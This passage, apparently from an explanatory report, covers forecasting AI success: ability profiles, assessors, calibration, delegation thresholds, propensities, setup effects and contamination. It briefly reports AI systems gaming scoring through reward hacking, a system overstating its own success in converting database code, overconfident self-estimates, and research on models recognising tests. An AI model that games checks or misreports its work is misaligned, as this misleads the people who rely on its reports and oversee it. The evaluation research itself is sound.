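
A forecaster who read "logical reasoning: 73.5%" could easily be misled about a new logic task, because the items in that examination differ at least as much in the knowledge they require as in the reasoning. OmniMath is the best of the five, since two of the four abilities it is sensitive to are ones it was meant to test. Six other benchmarks weren't sensitive to any ability.

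These results depend on some judgements by the researchers, who chose the cut-offs and translated each benchmark's stated purpose into their own scales. For example, they have no scale for reasoning about time, so they treated TempReason as a test of quantitative and logical reasoning. A benchmark that fails the sensitivity test can still be useful. If every item needs level-3 arithmetic, the score won't show how far above or below level 3 a system's ability is, but it will show whether the system can handle level 3, which may be all a hospital needs to know.

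Zhou and colleagues also rated a dozen benchmarks that people cite in arguments about whether language models can reason. Developers often report scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, as evidence of reasoning. Its questions require more knowledge than the rest of GPQA, but about the same amount of reasoning or slightly less. A model that improves on GPQA Diamond may therefore have learned more science without reasoning any better.

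*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, drew the opposite conclusion from a different kind of test. They gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, and added discs until the models failed. They took the failures as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning. On the ADeLe scales, the puzzles' reasoning demands stay at about levels 2 to 4, and the extra difficulty comes mostly from the volume of work. With seven discs, the shortest solution takes 127 moves, and with ten it takes 1,023. A model that makes an average of one mistake in a thousand moves will finish the first puzzle 88% of the time and the second 36% of the time, even though each move requires the same reasoning. Failures on long puzzles are therefore weak evidence that the models can't reason, though this doesn't prove that they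 reason well.

### What size and step-by-step reasoning improve

The 15 models were six from OpenAI, five Llama models from Meta, and four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Four of OpenAI's models and all of Meta's were ordinary language models, and the other six were reasoning models.

Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Larger models had higher abilities on the five knowledge scales than small ones, including small reasoning models. Reasoning models were better at quantitative and logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information and, to the researchers' surprise, modelling other minds. This pattern is more useful to a forecaster than a single index. It suggests that a small reasoning model could suit a task that needs careful thought about facts it is given, but not one that needs facts from elsewhere.

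It is less clear that step-by-step reasoning caused the difference. The researchers told the ordinary models to reason step by step too, but limited them to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models. The study therefore compared short reasoning on request with long reasoning learned in training. It also left out the original Qwen models, so it can't show how much they gained from DeepSeek's training.

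On nearly every scale, abilities rose less between the two largest models in a family than between smaller ones. The average scores show this too, although Zhou and colleagues present it as something averages can hide. Meta's models with 11, 90 and 405 billion weights scored 46.3%, 64.5% and 68.3% on the whole collection. The evidence comes from only one pair of largest models in each of two families, and DeepSeek's pair differ in size by a factor of only 2.3, so it is a weak basis for predicting how much further size will help.

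All 15 models are now old. The newest are a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 and the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and released a month later. Their profiles are still useful for testing the method, but not for judging a system on sale in late 2026. Anyone who can run a newer model can profile it, and Zhou and colleagues offer a shorter set of 6,179 items that gave similar profiles at about a third of the cost.

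### The choice of scales

Researchers chose the dimensions in ADeLe, whereas factor analysis derives its dimensions from the scores. They started from an earlier list of 14 capabilities based on research in human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They kept seven that apply to language models, split some of them after several rounds of discussion, and added the scales for knowledge, atypicality and volume. They counted two capabilities as different if they could imagine many tasks that need a lot of one but not the other. A different team might have split memory from attention, or added a scale for reasoning about time.

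Zhou and colleagues defend this with the example of reasoning. Until 2024, few models reasoned at length, so scales for reasoning might not have separated models very well, and factor analysis could have missed them. When reasoning models arrived, these scales became some of the most informative. This is a good argument for including scales that don't seem useful yet, but it can't show that the list contains whichever scale will matter next.

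Some of the scales also overlap. The scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with the scales for reasoning and for monitoring one's own thinking, so few items are high on it and low on either of the others. Most other pairs have low or moderate correlations. Six of the measures predict success almost as well as all 19, although the best six differ between model families. An observer can therefore probably forecast results with fewer scales. The overlap is more of a problem for identifying which ability was missing, because a failure on an item that is high on three scales has three possible explanations.

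The evidence on some scales is also thin. The curve for modelling other minds uses only 343 items for OpenAI's and Meta's models, 13 of them at level 5. It uses 1,237 items for DeepSeek's models, so these curves alone are not a safe basis for comparing their social abilities with those of the other eleven models. The comparison between OpenAI's own models is sounder because they answered the same items, but Zhou and colleagues warned in the preprint that results on this scale need caution.

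### The top of the scale

The hardest items are labelled 5+, meaning level 5 or above. There are few good ones, and the best models still solve many of them. OpenAI's o1 got 84.3% of the whole collection right. Its curves often haven't fallen to 50% by level 5, so the researchers have to guess where they would reach it.

To do this, they add an artificial point to every curve, which assumes that every system would fail every item at level 20. This point gets half of the total weight in the fit. It probably makes little difference for a system like Llama, whose success rate has already dropped below 40% at level 5, but it can matter a lot for a stronger system. In a simplified case, a system solves 88% of items at level 4, and the curve has to fall to about 2% at the artificial point. The log-odds go from 2 to −4, so the curve crosses 50% a third of the way from level 4 to the artificial point.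 This gives an ability of 9.3 with the artificial point at level 20, but the same answers would give an ability of 6 if the point were at level 10.

The artificial point also guarantees that every curve falls. Zhou and colleagues report that failures become steadily more common as demands rise. The raw data support this for most scales, but not for spatial reasoning. Among the items on which spatial reasoning was the highest demand, success didn't fall as the level rose, so the curves on that scale fall in large part because of the artificial point, which no system produced.

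The researchers plan to add harder items, which would help. They expect the existing ability estimates to stay almost the same, because weak systems will fail the new items anyway. That should be true for weak systems, but for a system with an estimated ability of 7, results on real items at levels 6 to 8 would replace a guess, and the estimate could change a lot. Higher levels are also harder to define. Under the rule of thumb, only one person in ten billion could solve an item at level 11, and fewer than ten billion people are alive today.

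### Whether a missing ability causes a failure

Zhou and colleagues say that comparing an item's demands with a system's abilities gives a causal explanation of the system's failures. In the example with four abilities, the explanation would be that the system fails because its second ability is 2 and the item requires 4. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments don't establish it. They show that systems fail more often on items with higher ratings, which could also happen if the ratings were correlated with something else that makes items hard.

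A system's ability score on one scale comes from items that may be equally demanding on other scales. Suppose a system knows plenty of science but is poor at logic. If many of the level-4 science items also need level-4 logic, the system will fail those items, and its profile will show a weakness in science that it doesn't have. Atypicality, volume and guessability alone also predict a good share of successes and failures, although none of them is a skill.

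A causal test would change one demand and keep the others the same. A letter that reports four faults might be rated higher than a letter that reports one for volume, for attention and for identifying relevant information. To separate length from the number of faults, the manager could add two paragraphs about the weather to the letter with one fault and shorten the letter with four faults to four plain sentences. If the system fails on the short letter and succeeds on the long one, its trouble is with keeping track of several faults, not with length. Zhou and colleagues' comparisons of existing items can suggest which changes to try first.

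## Predicting success on a single task

To decide whether to give the system a particular letter, the manager needs a good estimate of its chance of success on that letter, but she doesn't need to know why it fails. An ability profile gives only a rough estimate, because most letters make several demands at once and the profile doesn't show how those demands combine. She can train a separate predictor, which researchers call an *assessor*, to learn this from the system's past results. An assessor uses a description of the letter, not the system's answer, so it can produce an estimate before anyone pays to run the system.

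### Building an assessor

The work starts with a record of successes and failures, which has to be marked correctly. Zhou and colleagues had two language models mark the answers, dropped about 12% of the items because the two did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers, and checked a sample of 100 marks by hand, finding 98 correct. A system's own reports can be much less reliable. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) checked 216 pieces of database code that an AI system had converted from one database product to another. They could show that 108 were correct, fewer than the system had reported. An assessor trained on such reports would learn to predict whether the system will report success rather than whether it will succeed.

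The record also comes from one particular setup. Grynets and colleagues tested a configuration change on three installations. One recognised what users wanted 4.6 percentage points more often, another did so 3.4 points less often, and the third did not change. So if the manager rewrites her instructions to the system, she should check whether the old assessor still works.

Next, she describes each item by a list of *features*. For a letter, these could be the number of faults, the number of words, or the demand levels that a language model assigns using the rubrics.

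She then trains a *classifier*, a program that learns from marked examples how likely each outcome is. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a *random forest*, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the letter report more than two faults?", and predicts the success rate of past items with the same answers. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages their predictions. A forest can learn that length lowers the success rate only in letters with several faults, whereas a simple weighted sum of the features cannot.

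The last step is to test the assessor on items it was not trained on, and the result depends on how unfamiliar those items are. The manager could hold back a random tenth of her letters, train the assessor on the rest, and repeat this with a different tenth each time until it has predicted the result for every letter once. For a harder test, she could hold back every letter about heating, so that the training letters include none of that kind. For the hardest test, she could use letters from another housing association. An assessor that does well only on the random tenths may have learned little more than the peculiarities of her collection.

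### Demand levels, word embeddings and full text

Zhou and colleagues ran this series of tests on their 16,108 items, with three kinds of assessor for each of their 15 language models.

One kind of predictor used the 18 demand levels and the measure of how hard an answer is to guess. A second kind used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words that have similar uses. It averaged the embeddings of all the words in a question, which discards word order. For the third kind, the researchers *fine-tuned* (further trained) a Llama model with 8 billion weights to predict success from the full text of the question.

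The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. Stronger models count for more in these averages.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks | Training time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) | 4 seconds |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) | 160 seconds |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) | 300 hours |

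On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked items as well as the assessor trained on demand levels, but its probabilities were less accurate. Its training also took 270,000 times as long and needed a graphics processor, while the assessor trained in four seconds on a laptop's ordinary processor. Those four seconds don't include producing the demand levels, which requires a language model to rate every item on 18 scales. The same ratings can be used for any number of systems, but each new item has to be rated before the assessor can make a prediction about it.

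On new benchmarks, the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.39 for the largest Llama model. The design of the test may explain this. When researchers withhold a hard benchmark, the remaining training items are easier on average, so an assessor that has learned nothing useful will give the withheld items high forecasts, and it will give low forecasts when the withheld benchmark is easy. If researchers then pool the forecasts across benchmarks, failures tend to have higher forecasts than successes.

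The demand levels were less useful for o1, the strongest model in the study, than the averages suggest. Their AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, hardly better than the fine-tuned assessor's 0.70. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the assessor on the new benchmarks. The demand levels still gave much more accurate probabilities for o1, with a calibration error of 0.02 against the assessor's 0.10.

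Zhou and colleagues blame the shortage of items hard enough for reasoning models, and the many combinations of demands that their 20 benchmarks don't cover. They expect a broader collection of items could make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but they haven't tested this. Until someone does, o1's figures are probably a better guide than the averages to how well the method would work on a model from late 2026.

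### Why named features travel better

A word can predict success in one collection of tasks for reasons that don't apply in another. Suppose a system does well on a benchmark of simple medical calculations. An assessor that works from words might learn that "patient" and "dose" predict success. If the next benchmark asks about rare diseases, the same words will appear in much harder questions, and the assessor will confidently predict success and be wrong. An assessor that uses demand levels is less likely to make this mistake, because the new questions would get higher ratings for medical knowledge, and it was trained on data showing how success changes as those ratings rise.

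Some of the 19 measures are better than others at predicting success on new benchmarks. Atypicality, volume and guessability alone gave an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on new benchmarks. The six most useful measures, guessability and five of the skill and knowledge scales, gave 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. The other 13 added almost nothing on new benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success without any training, from the ability profile alone. For each scale, they calculated the chance of success from the gap between ability and demand, using the item response formula with a slope of 1. They then combined these chances and a value for guessability, p₁ to pₙ, in a generalised average:

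forecast = ((p₁ʳ + p₂ʳ + … + pₙʳ) / n)^(1/r)

The lower r is, the more a single low value pulls down the result. In the earlier example with four abilities, the separate chances were 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. With r = 1, the formula gives their average, 67%, even though the system is far too weak on one scale. With r = 0.25 it gives 57%, and as r approaches 0 the result approaches 52%. The best setting was r = 0.25, with an AUROC of 0.76 on the same items the researchers used to measure the abilities. The calibration error was 0.11, so the formula is useful for ranking tasks but not for estimating the chance of success on a single task.

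### Asking the system itself

The manager could avoid this work by asking the system how likely it is to handle a letter correctly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models this question for each of 1,140 programming tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were better at this and less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate.

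They also measured what overconfidence costs. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one, and showed it the results of its earlier contracts. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew in advance which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

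GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident, kept accepting about as many contracts as before and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although it was no better than before at telling which tasks it could solve. Turning down contracts helped only because the model's estimates were already somewhat better than chance, so the contracts it refused were worse than the ones it took.

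The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, with some added caution. Most of the loss therefore came from errors in those probabilities, which a user can correct using a record of how often the model succeeds when it estimates a 90% chance of success.

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose even on tasks they eventually failed. Models that reasoned at length were no better than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are over a year old, so current models may do better.

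The way a user asks also matters. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models were less overconfident on hard tasks when they gave their confidence and their answer in separate steps. But a model's stated probability may reflect how firmly it is committed to its answer more than its chance of being right, according to the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), when people solve short logic problems, their confidence better predicts whether they are right, and their sense of effort better predicts how long they take. If models are similar, the manager might also ask about effort to plan her costs.

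An assessor has the advantage of learning from a model's past results instead of relying on its stated confidence. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which assessors predicted success on more than 100 tasks better than the models' own confidence did. Asking a model for its confidence is still a sensible first step for someone with no record of its results, if she treats the answers as a ranking and not as probabilities. A later section compares predictors that other researchers have built from follow-up questions or internal activations.

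### Agents that act in many steps

For an agent that takes many actions, a single probability of success leaves out too much. The agent may reach its goal but do damage on the way, or succeed from one starting point and fail from another. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an agent by a list of capabilities. Each entry gives what the agent is trying to achieve, the conditions that matter, and the likely outcomes with their probabilities. The list is a *symbolic* model, written in statements that a person can read and a planning program can use.

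Their example is a robot that has to clean a room. One rule applies when the robot has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger:

| Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 50% | The room is clean and the robot needs charging |
| 25% | The room is clean and the robot is at the charger |
| 25% | The room is still dirty and the robot needs charging |

An assessor would put the chance of success at 75%. The symbolic model also shows that the robot will usually need charging afterwards, which matters to anyone who wants it to clean a second room.

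The method learns these rules by choosing informative tests to run on the agent. Suppose the robot has the vacuum cleaner, and only two other facts matter, whether it is charged and whether it is at the charger. The robot has cleaned the room when both were true and failed when neither was. The method keeps two models that fit these results. In the pessimistic model, the robot succeeds only in the situation where it has already done so. In the optimistic model, it could also succeed in the two untried situations. Repeating a test would do little to narrow the gap between the models, so the next test should start from an untried situation. With 20 such facts, there would be more than a million situations, far too many to try.

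The program therefore searches for a sequence of instructions after which the two models predict very different outcomes, gives those instructions to the agent and updates both models. It stops when time runs out or when 20 tests in a row have revealed nothing new. Bramblett and colleagues prove that if the two models agree, they match the agent's real behaviour under two conditions. The chosen facts must be enough to describe that behaviour, and the tests must have produced every possible outcome. The second condition is hard to meet for rare accidents, which may not happen in a few hundred tests.

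*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a method that learns a probabilistic model of an agent by choosing what to ask it. A newer method also discovers capabilities that were not listed in advance, and some of those it found were odd. An agent that ran on GPT-4.1-mini had to fetch a blue key in a small grid of locked doors and lava. It succeeded 80% of the time from the north-west quarter but failed when it started near the key. A simulated robot run by a small Llama model put a green block on a yellow one about 6% of the time, and 40% of the time it picked up the whole tower. A user who knew only the overall success rates would not know where to start the first agent or what to keep away from the second.

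Chosen tests worked better than random ones. Bramblett and colleagues measured the average gap between the probabilities a model predicted and those they observed. In the grid, choosing the tests made this gap about 60% smaller than random testing did. For the block-stacking robot, the gap was only about 20% smaller, because the robot behaved so erratically that the program learned less from each test.

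The method needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state, and someone has to define how raw states translate into facts such as "the robot is charged". If the manager wanted to know what an agent would do to her repair records, she could meet the first requirement with a test copy of them. She couldn't easily meet it for an agent that telephones tenants.

### When to delegate

Suppose that a correct work order saves the manager one unit of staff time and a wrong one costs her nine, because a plumber goes to the wrong flat. If the system's chance of success on a letter is p, her expected gain from delegating it is

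p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is positive only if p is above 90%. In general, if a success gains g and a failure loses c, she should delegate when p is above c / (g + c). Vafa and colleagues used this threshold with g set to 1. In the programming contracts, where g and c were both $1, the threshold was 50%.

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when forecasts are wrong. Out of 1,000 letters, the system would correctly handle 98% of the 500 easy ones, 85% of the 300 medium ones and 60% of the 200 hard ones.

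| Forecaster | Forecasts (easy, medium, hard) | Letters delegated | Successes | Failures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 98%, 85%, 60% | 500 | 490 | 10 | 400 |
| Overconfident | 99%, 93%, 80% | 800 | 745 | 55 | 250 |
| Very overconfident | 99%, 96%, 92% | 1,000 | 865 | 135 | −350 |
| Underconfident | 88%, 75%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four forecasters rank the letters in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. Their net gains differ only because their calibration differs. Too little confidence also reduces net gain, because the manager misses the 400 units she could have gained from the easy letters.

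Near the threshold, a small error in the forecast can turn an expected gain into a loss. Each percentage point of success is worth 0.1 units per letter, or 100 units over 1,000 letters. If an assessor puts the chance of success at 92% for 1,000 letters, the manager expects to gain 200 units. If the true rate is 88%, she loses 200. The average calibration error of the demand levels on new benchmarks is also four points. That average covers forecasts of every size, so the error among forecasts above 90% could be smaller or larger, and she should check that range on her own letters. If 190 out of 200 such letters succeed, the true rate is probably between 91% and 97%. If the forecasts are too high, she can replace them with the success rates she has observed for letters with similar forecasts.

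Calibration alone isn't enough, as the flat forecast for the ten letters showed. In this example, a flat forecast would give every letter 86.5%, and the manager would delegate nothing. The figures for o1, which got 84.3% of the items right, allow a rough estimate of the gain from better ranking. The estimate assumes that the assessor is perfectly calibrated and that its scores for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.85, as on familiar tasks, a user with the manager's gains and losses would delegate about 570 tasks out of 1,000 and gain about 355 units. With an AUROC of 0.71, as on new benchmarks, she would delegate about 355 tasks and gain about 125 units. Even the weaker assessor helps, because without one she would delegate nothing.

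### Choosing between models and refusing tasks

The manager can use the same calculation to choose between models, which engineers call *routing*. She estimates each model's chance of success on a letter, works out the expected gain and subtracts the price of running the model. In this invented example, the small model costs 0.01 units per letter and the large one 0.1.

| Letter | Small model: chance, net gain | Large model: chance, net gain | Best choice |
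|---|---|---|---|
| One fault | 99%, 0.89 | 99.5%, 0.85 | small model |
| Two faults | 93%, 0.29 | 97%, 0.60 | large model |
| Several faults | 60%, −3.01 | 80%, −1.10 | staff |

The large model is better on every letter, but on the easiest ones the improvement isn't worth the price. The table also sets the value of giving a letter to staff at zero. If staff make mistakes too, or are short of time, that value changes and so does the threshold.

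Companies now sell systems that work this way. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (SinapisAI, 2026) describes one that estimates how well each model will do on a request and weighs this against cost. Across nine benchmarks, it had the highest average score and the lowest average cost of the methods compared, and each request cost 74% to 98% less than with the best-scoring alternative. Only part of these savings comes from prediction, because the system can also have several models work on one request.

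A router can use a single assessor for all its models. Zhou and colleagues trained one on the results of all 15 models, with each model's identity as an extra feature, and it predicted about as well as 15 separate assessors. A newly released model would still have to answer a set of test items first, since the assessor would have no results for it.

Assessors can also screen out tasks that no model should attempt. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a small language model predicted the failures of a larger one before the larger one ran. Refusing the tasks with poor forecasts avoided nearly half of the failures and saved a good deal of computing. A user judging such a rule also needs to know how many successes it gives up. In the example with 1,000 letters, the accurate forecaster holds back 500, of which the system would have handled 375 correctly. Refusing them is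 still right when a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, but her staff will do a lot of work that the system could have done.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that refusals could also limit what a model will help with. For example, a developer could have the model refuse any request above a certain demand level on the natural sciences scale. They think this would work better than trying to make the model forget what it knows. Because the scales measure difficulty and not purpose, the rule would also block legitimate questions above that level from chemistry students.

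## Why a sound ability profile can still mispredict

Suppose the manager has a good ability profile of a system and an assessor that did well on her test letters, so she starts delegating. Two months later, her staff find that a fifth of the work orders the assessor had rated above 90% are wrong. The letters may have changed, and assessors lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. If the profile came from other systems' scores, its factors may also have shifted. But if the letters look much like the old ones and the profile is still right about what the system can do, she has to look for a cause that an ability profile doesn't cover.

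### What the system tends to do

Some tenants forget to give their flat number in their letters. If the manager asks whether such a letter includes one, the system correctly answers no, but when it writes the work order, it fills in a plausible number. The system has the ability to notice the gap, but it also has a propensity to answer without enough information.

Because a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two item response curves. One rises at the lower limit of the range that an item tolerates, and the other falls at the upper limit:

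P = A × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))

Here θ is the system's propensity, l and u are the two limits, and a is the slope. The constant A raises the peak to 100%, so a system in the middle of a narrow range does as well as one in the middle of a wide range. The slope is steeper for narrow ranges, which keeps the chance of success close to 50% at each limit. If an item has no upper limit, the second curve drops out, leaving the ordinary item response curve.

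One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best choice. On a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk, the limits are −3 and 1. A system that is only a little too cautious takes the certain $10, but only a reckless one takes the long shot. With a basic slope of 1, which the method raises to 1.65 for a range this wide, the formula gives these chances:

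| Propensity | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the best offer | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

The researchers gave 12 models about 250 multiple-choice questions on each of four propensities, then fitted θ to each model's right and wrong answers. Without any instructions about risk, Llama 3.2 had a θ of −2.79, and a small Llama model trained on R1's outputs had a θ of 1.10. The formula gives them 63% and 49% chances of choosing the best offer, with errors that tend to be in opposite directions. It gives GPT-4o, with a θ of −1.34, a 99% chance. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the two Llama models couldn't work out the value of a bet.

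Instructions could change most of these values. When the researchers told models to be more or less cautious, the measured propensity usually followed the instruction closely. A propensity is therefore often easier to correct than a missing ability, but it is also easier to disturb. If the manager adds "always produce a complete work order" to her instructions, she may get more invented flat numbers.

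Adding propensities to an assessor improved its predictions only slightly. One test used 360 questions, half of which the supplied text didn't answer. Adding a rating for the propensity to answer without enough information raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.689 for models told to behave neutrally. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tried six benchmarks not designed to test propensities. Adding ratings for three propensities raised the AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the assessor hadn't seen, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

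These gains would not make a bad assessor good, but they appear on unfamiliar tasks, where assessors most need help, and may be much larger on particular items. For example, the tendency to invent flat numbers does harm only when a letter omits the number, but it could ruin nearly every order of that kind.

Romero, Li and colleagues have since published scales for 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, competitiveness and conformity, with 8,376 questions (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). In one example, a system has to process a large dataset. It can use a shared group of computers and finish in an hour, or work alone for five hours, miss the client's deadline and lose a $500 fee. The scale's lower limit for this item is −1, so a system whose bias towards working alone is stronger than that will probably make the wrong choice.

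A language model wrote each question to fit a target range, and a second model then rated the question's range without being shown the target. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. A difference of one level can matter a good deal. In the example with the three offers, going from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of success from 54% to 17%. Romero and colleagues say the comparison tests only whether the material is consistent with itself, because nobody knows the true ranges. They have not yet used the battery to measure any system, so it is too early to say which of the 28 scales help to predict anything.

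Systems differ in their propensities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, on *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a gap in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking can also distort the ability profile itself, because an automatic marker that fails to detect it will record a success.

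Errors caused by a propensity tend to go in one direction, occur on items that should be easy, and change with the instructions. The manager could run 40 letters that lack a flat number through the system twice, adding an instruction the second time to write "not given" for any missing detail. If invented numbers fall from 30 to two, the system could already detect the gaps, and the added instruction is the remedy. If they hardly fall, the system may be unable to detect the gaps, or the habit may be too strong for one sentence to change. She can find out which by asking it separately whether each letter gives a flat number.

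### The model and its setup

A score belongs to a model together with its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the software alone can matter. The system plays simple two-dimensional games without any instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal of each. The score for a level is

score = (human actions / system's actions)²

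up to a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains.

In November 2026, the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

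OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains where such gaps come from, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, so the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

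ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A forecaster who had only the standard results would think that reasoning effort mattered a lot, since raising it from low to maximum adds 45 points to the score. With the adapted setup, the same change adds less than one point. The setup changes which other factors matter, so she can't correct for it by adding a fixed bonus to every forecast.

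ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which setup to use. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. OpenAI recommends testing its models with the settings in its own products. The Decoder reported that they also disputed whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. OpenAI prefers the higher one, and its argument is good if the aim is to predict how its products will behave. The lower score is a better guide for a user whose own software discards the model's reasoning.

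A setup can also supply skill that the model lacks. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using handwritten software, scored 97.1% in a game environment the programmers knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one. These results come from only one pair of environments, but a profile measured with such software would partly reflect the programmers' knowledge of the game.

The manager's letters are short and the system handles each one separately, so lost reasoning probably matters little to her. It would matter much more for an agent that followed a repair for three weeks. If results change after somebody alters the instructions, tools or connecting software, she can run the same letters under the old and new setups.

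She should then look at the letters whose result changed. Suppose that out of 200 letters, 18 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the new setup were no better or worse than the old, each of these 22 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the new setup is almost certainly worse. Comparing the two success rates as if they came from different letters would be much less conclusive.

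### Items the system has already seen

*Contamination* means that a model's training text includes test questions and their answers. The model can then pass an item from memory, as several models did with the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

Memorised items distort a profile most at the highest levels. In this invented example, a system with an ability of 4 has memorised 30% of the items at every level and gets all of those right:

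| Demand level | Success rate on new items | Success rate with 30% memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 81% |
| 4 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 27% | 49% |

The measured ability rises from 4 to almost 5, but the system will still perform at an ability of 4 on new items, so every forecast for a demanding task will be too high.

A recent result suggests that memory of training data can greatly inflate a test score. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on a company blog, reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Old flaws often have public descriptions, which the model may have read in training. But the replacement flaws may also be harder to exploit, in which case memory explains only part of the 61-point drop. Testing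 the model on old and new flaws of equal difficulty would separate the two effects.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked more directly for contamination in 11 models with public weights, using a set of 400 questions about whether an AI system is in a test or in use. In the first check, each model had to continue a question from its first 60%. A model that has memorised the question should reproduce the rest, but none of the continuations had much in common with the real endings.

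The second check used the probabilities that a model gives to each successive word. Text from the training data usually gets higher probabilities than similar text that wasn't in that data. All the models Manek tested gave the questions lower probabilities than they gave a comparison set, which is the opposite of what memorising would produce. The evidence is good but incomplete, because the two sets shared some material, and neither check would detect a model that had been trained on general discussions of the same subject. The second check also requires the word probabilities, which many companies don't provide, while anyone who can send text to a model can try the first.

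Secret test items offer better protection. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report the best scores only on tasks they don't publish, though they describe even their fully private set as only "theoretically" free from leakage. The manager's letters are private too, so her own record is less likely to be contaminated than a published profile. If a system does much worse on her letters than its profile predicts for their demand levels, one possible reason is that it memorised test items. She could test this by changing the names, numbers and facts in some of the published items so that the answers change too, and seeing whether the system still gets them right.

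### Systems that recognise a test

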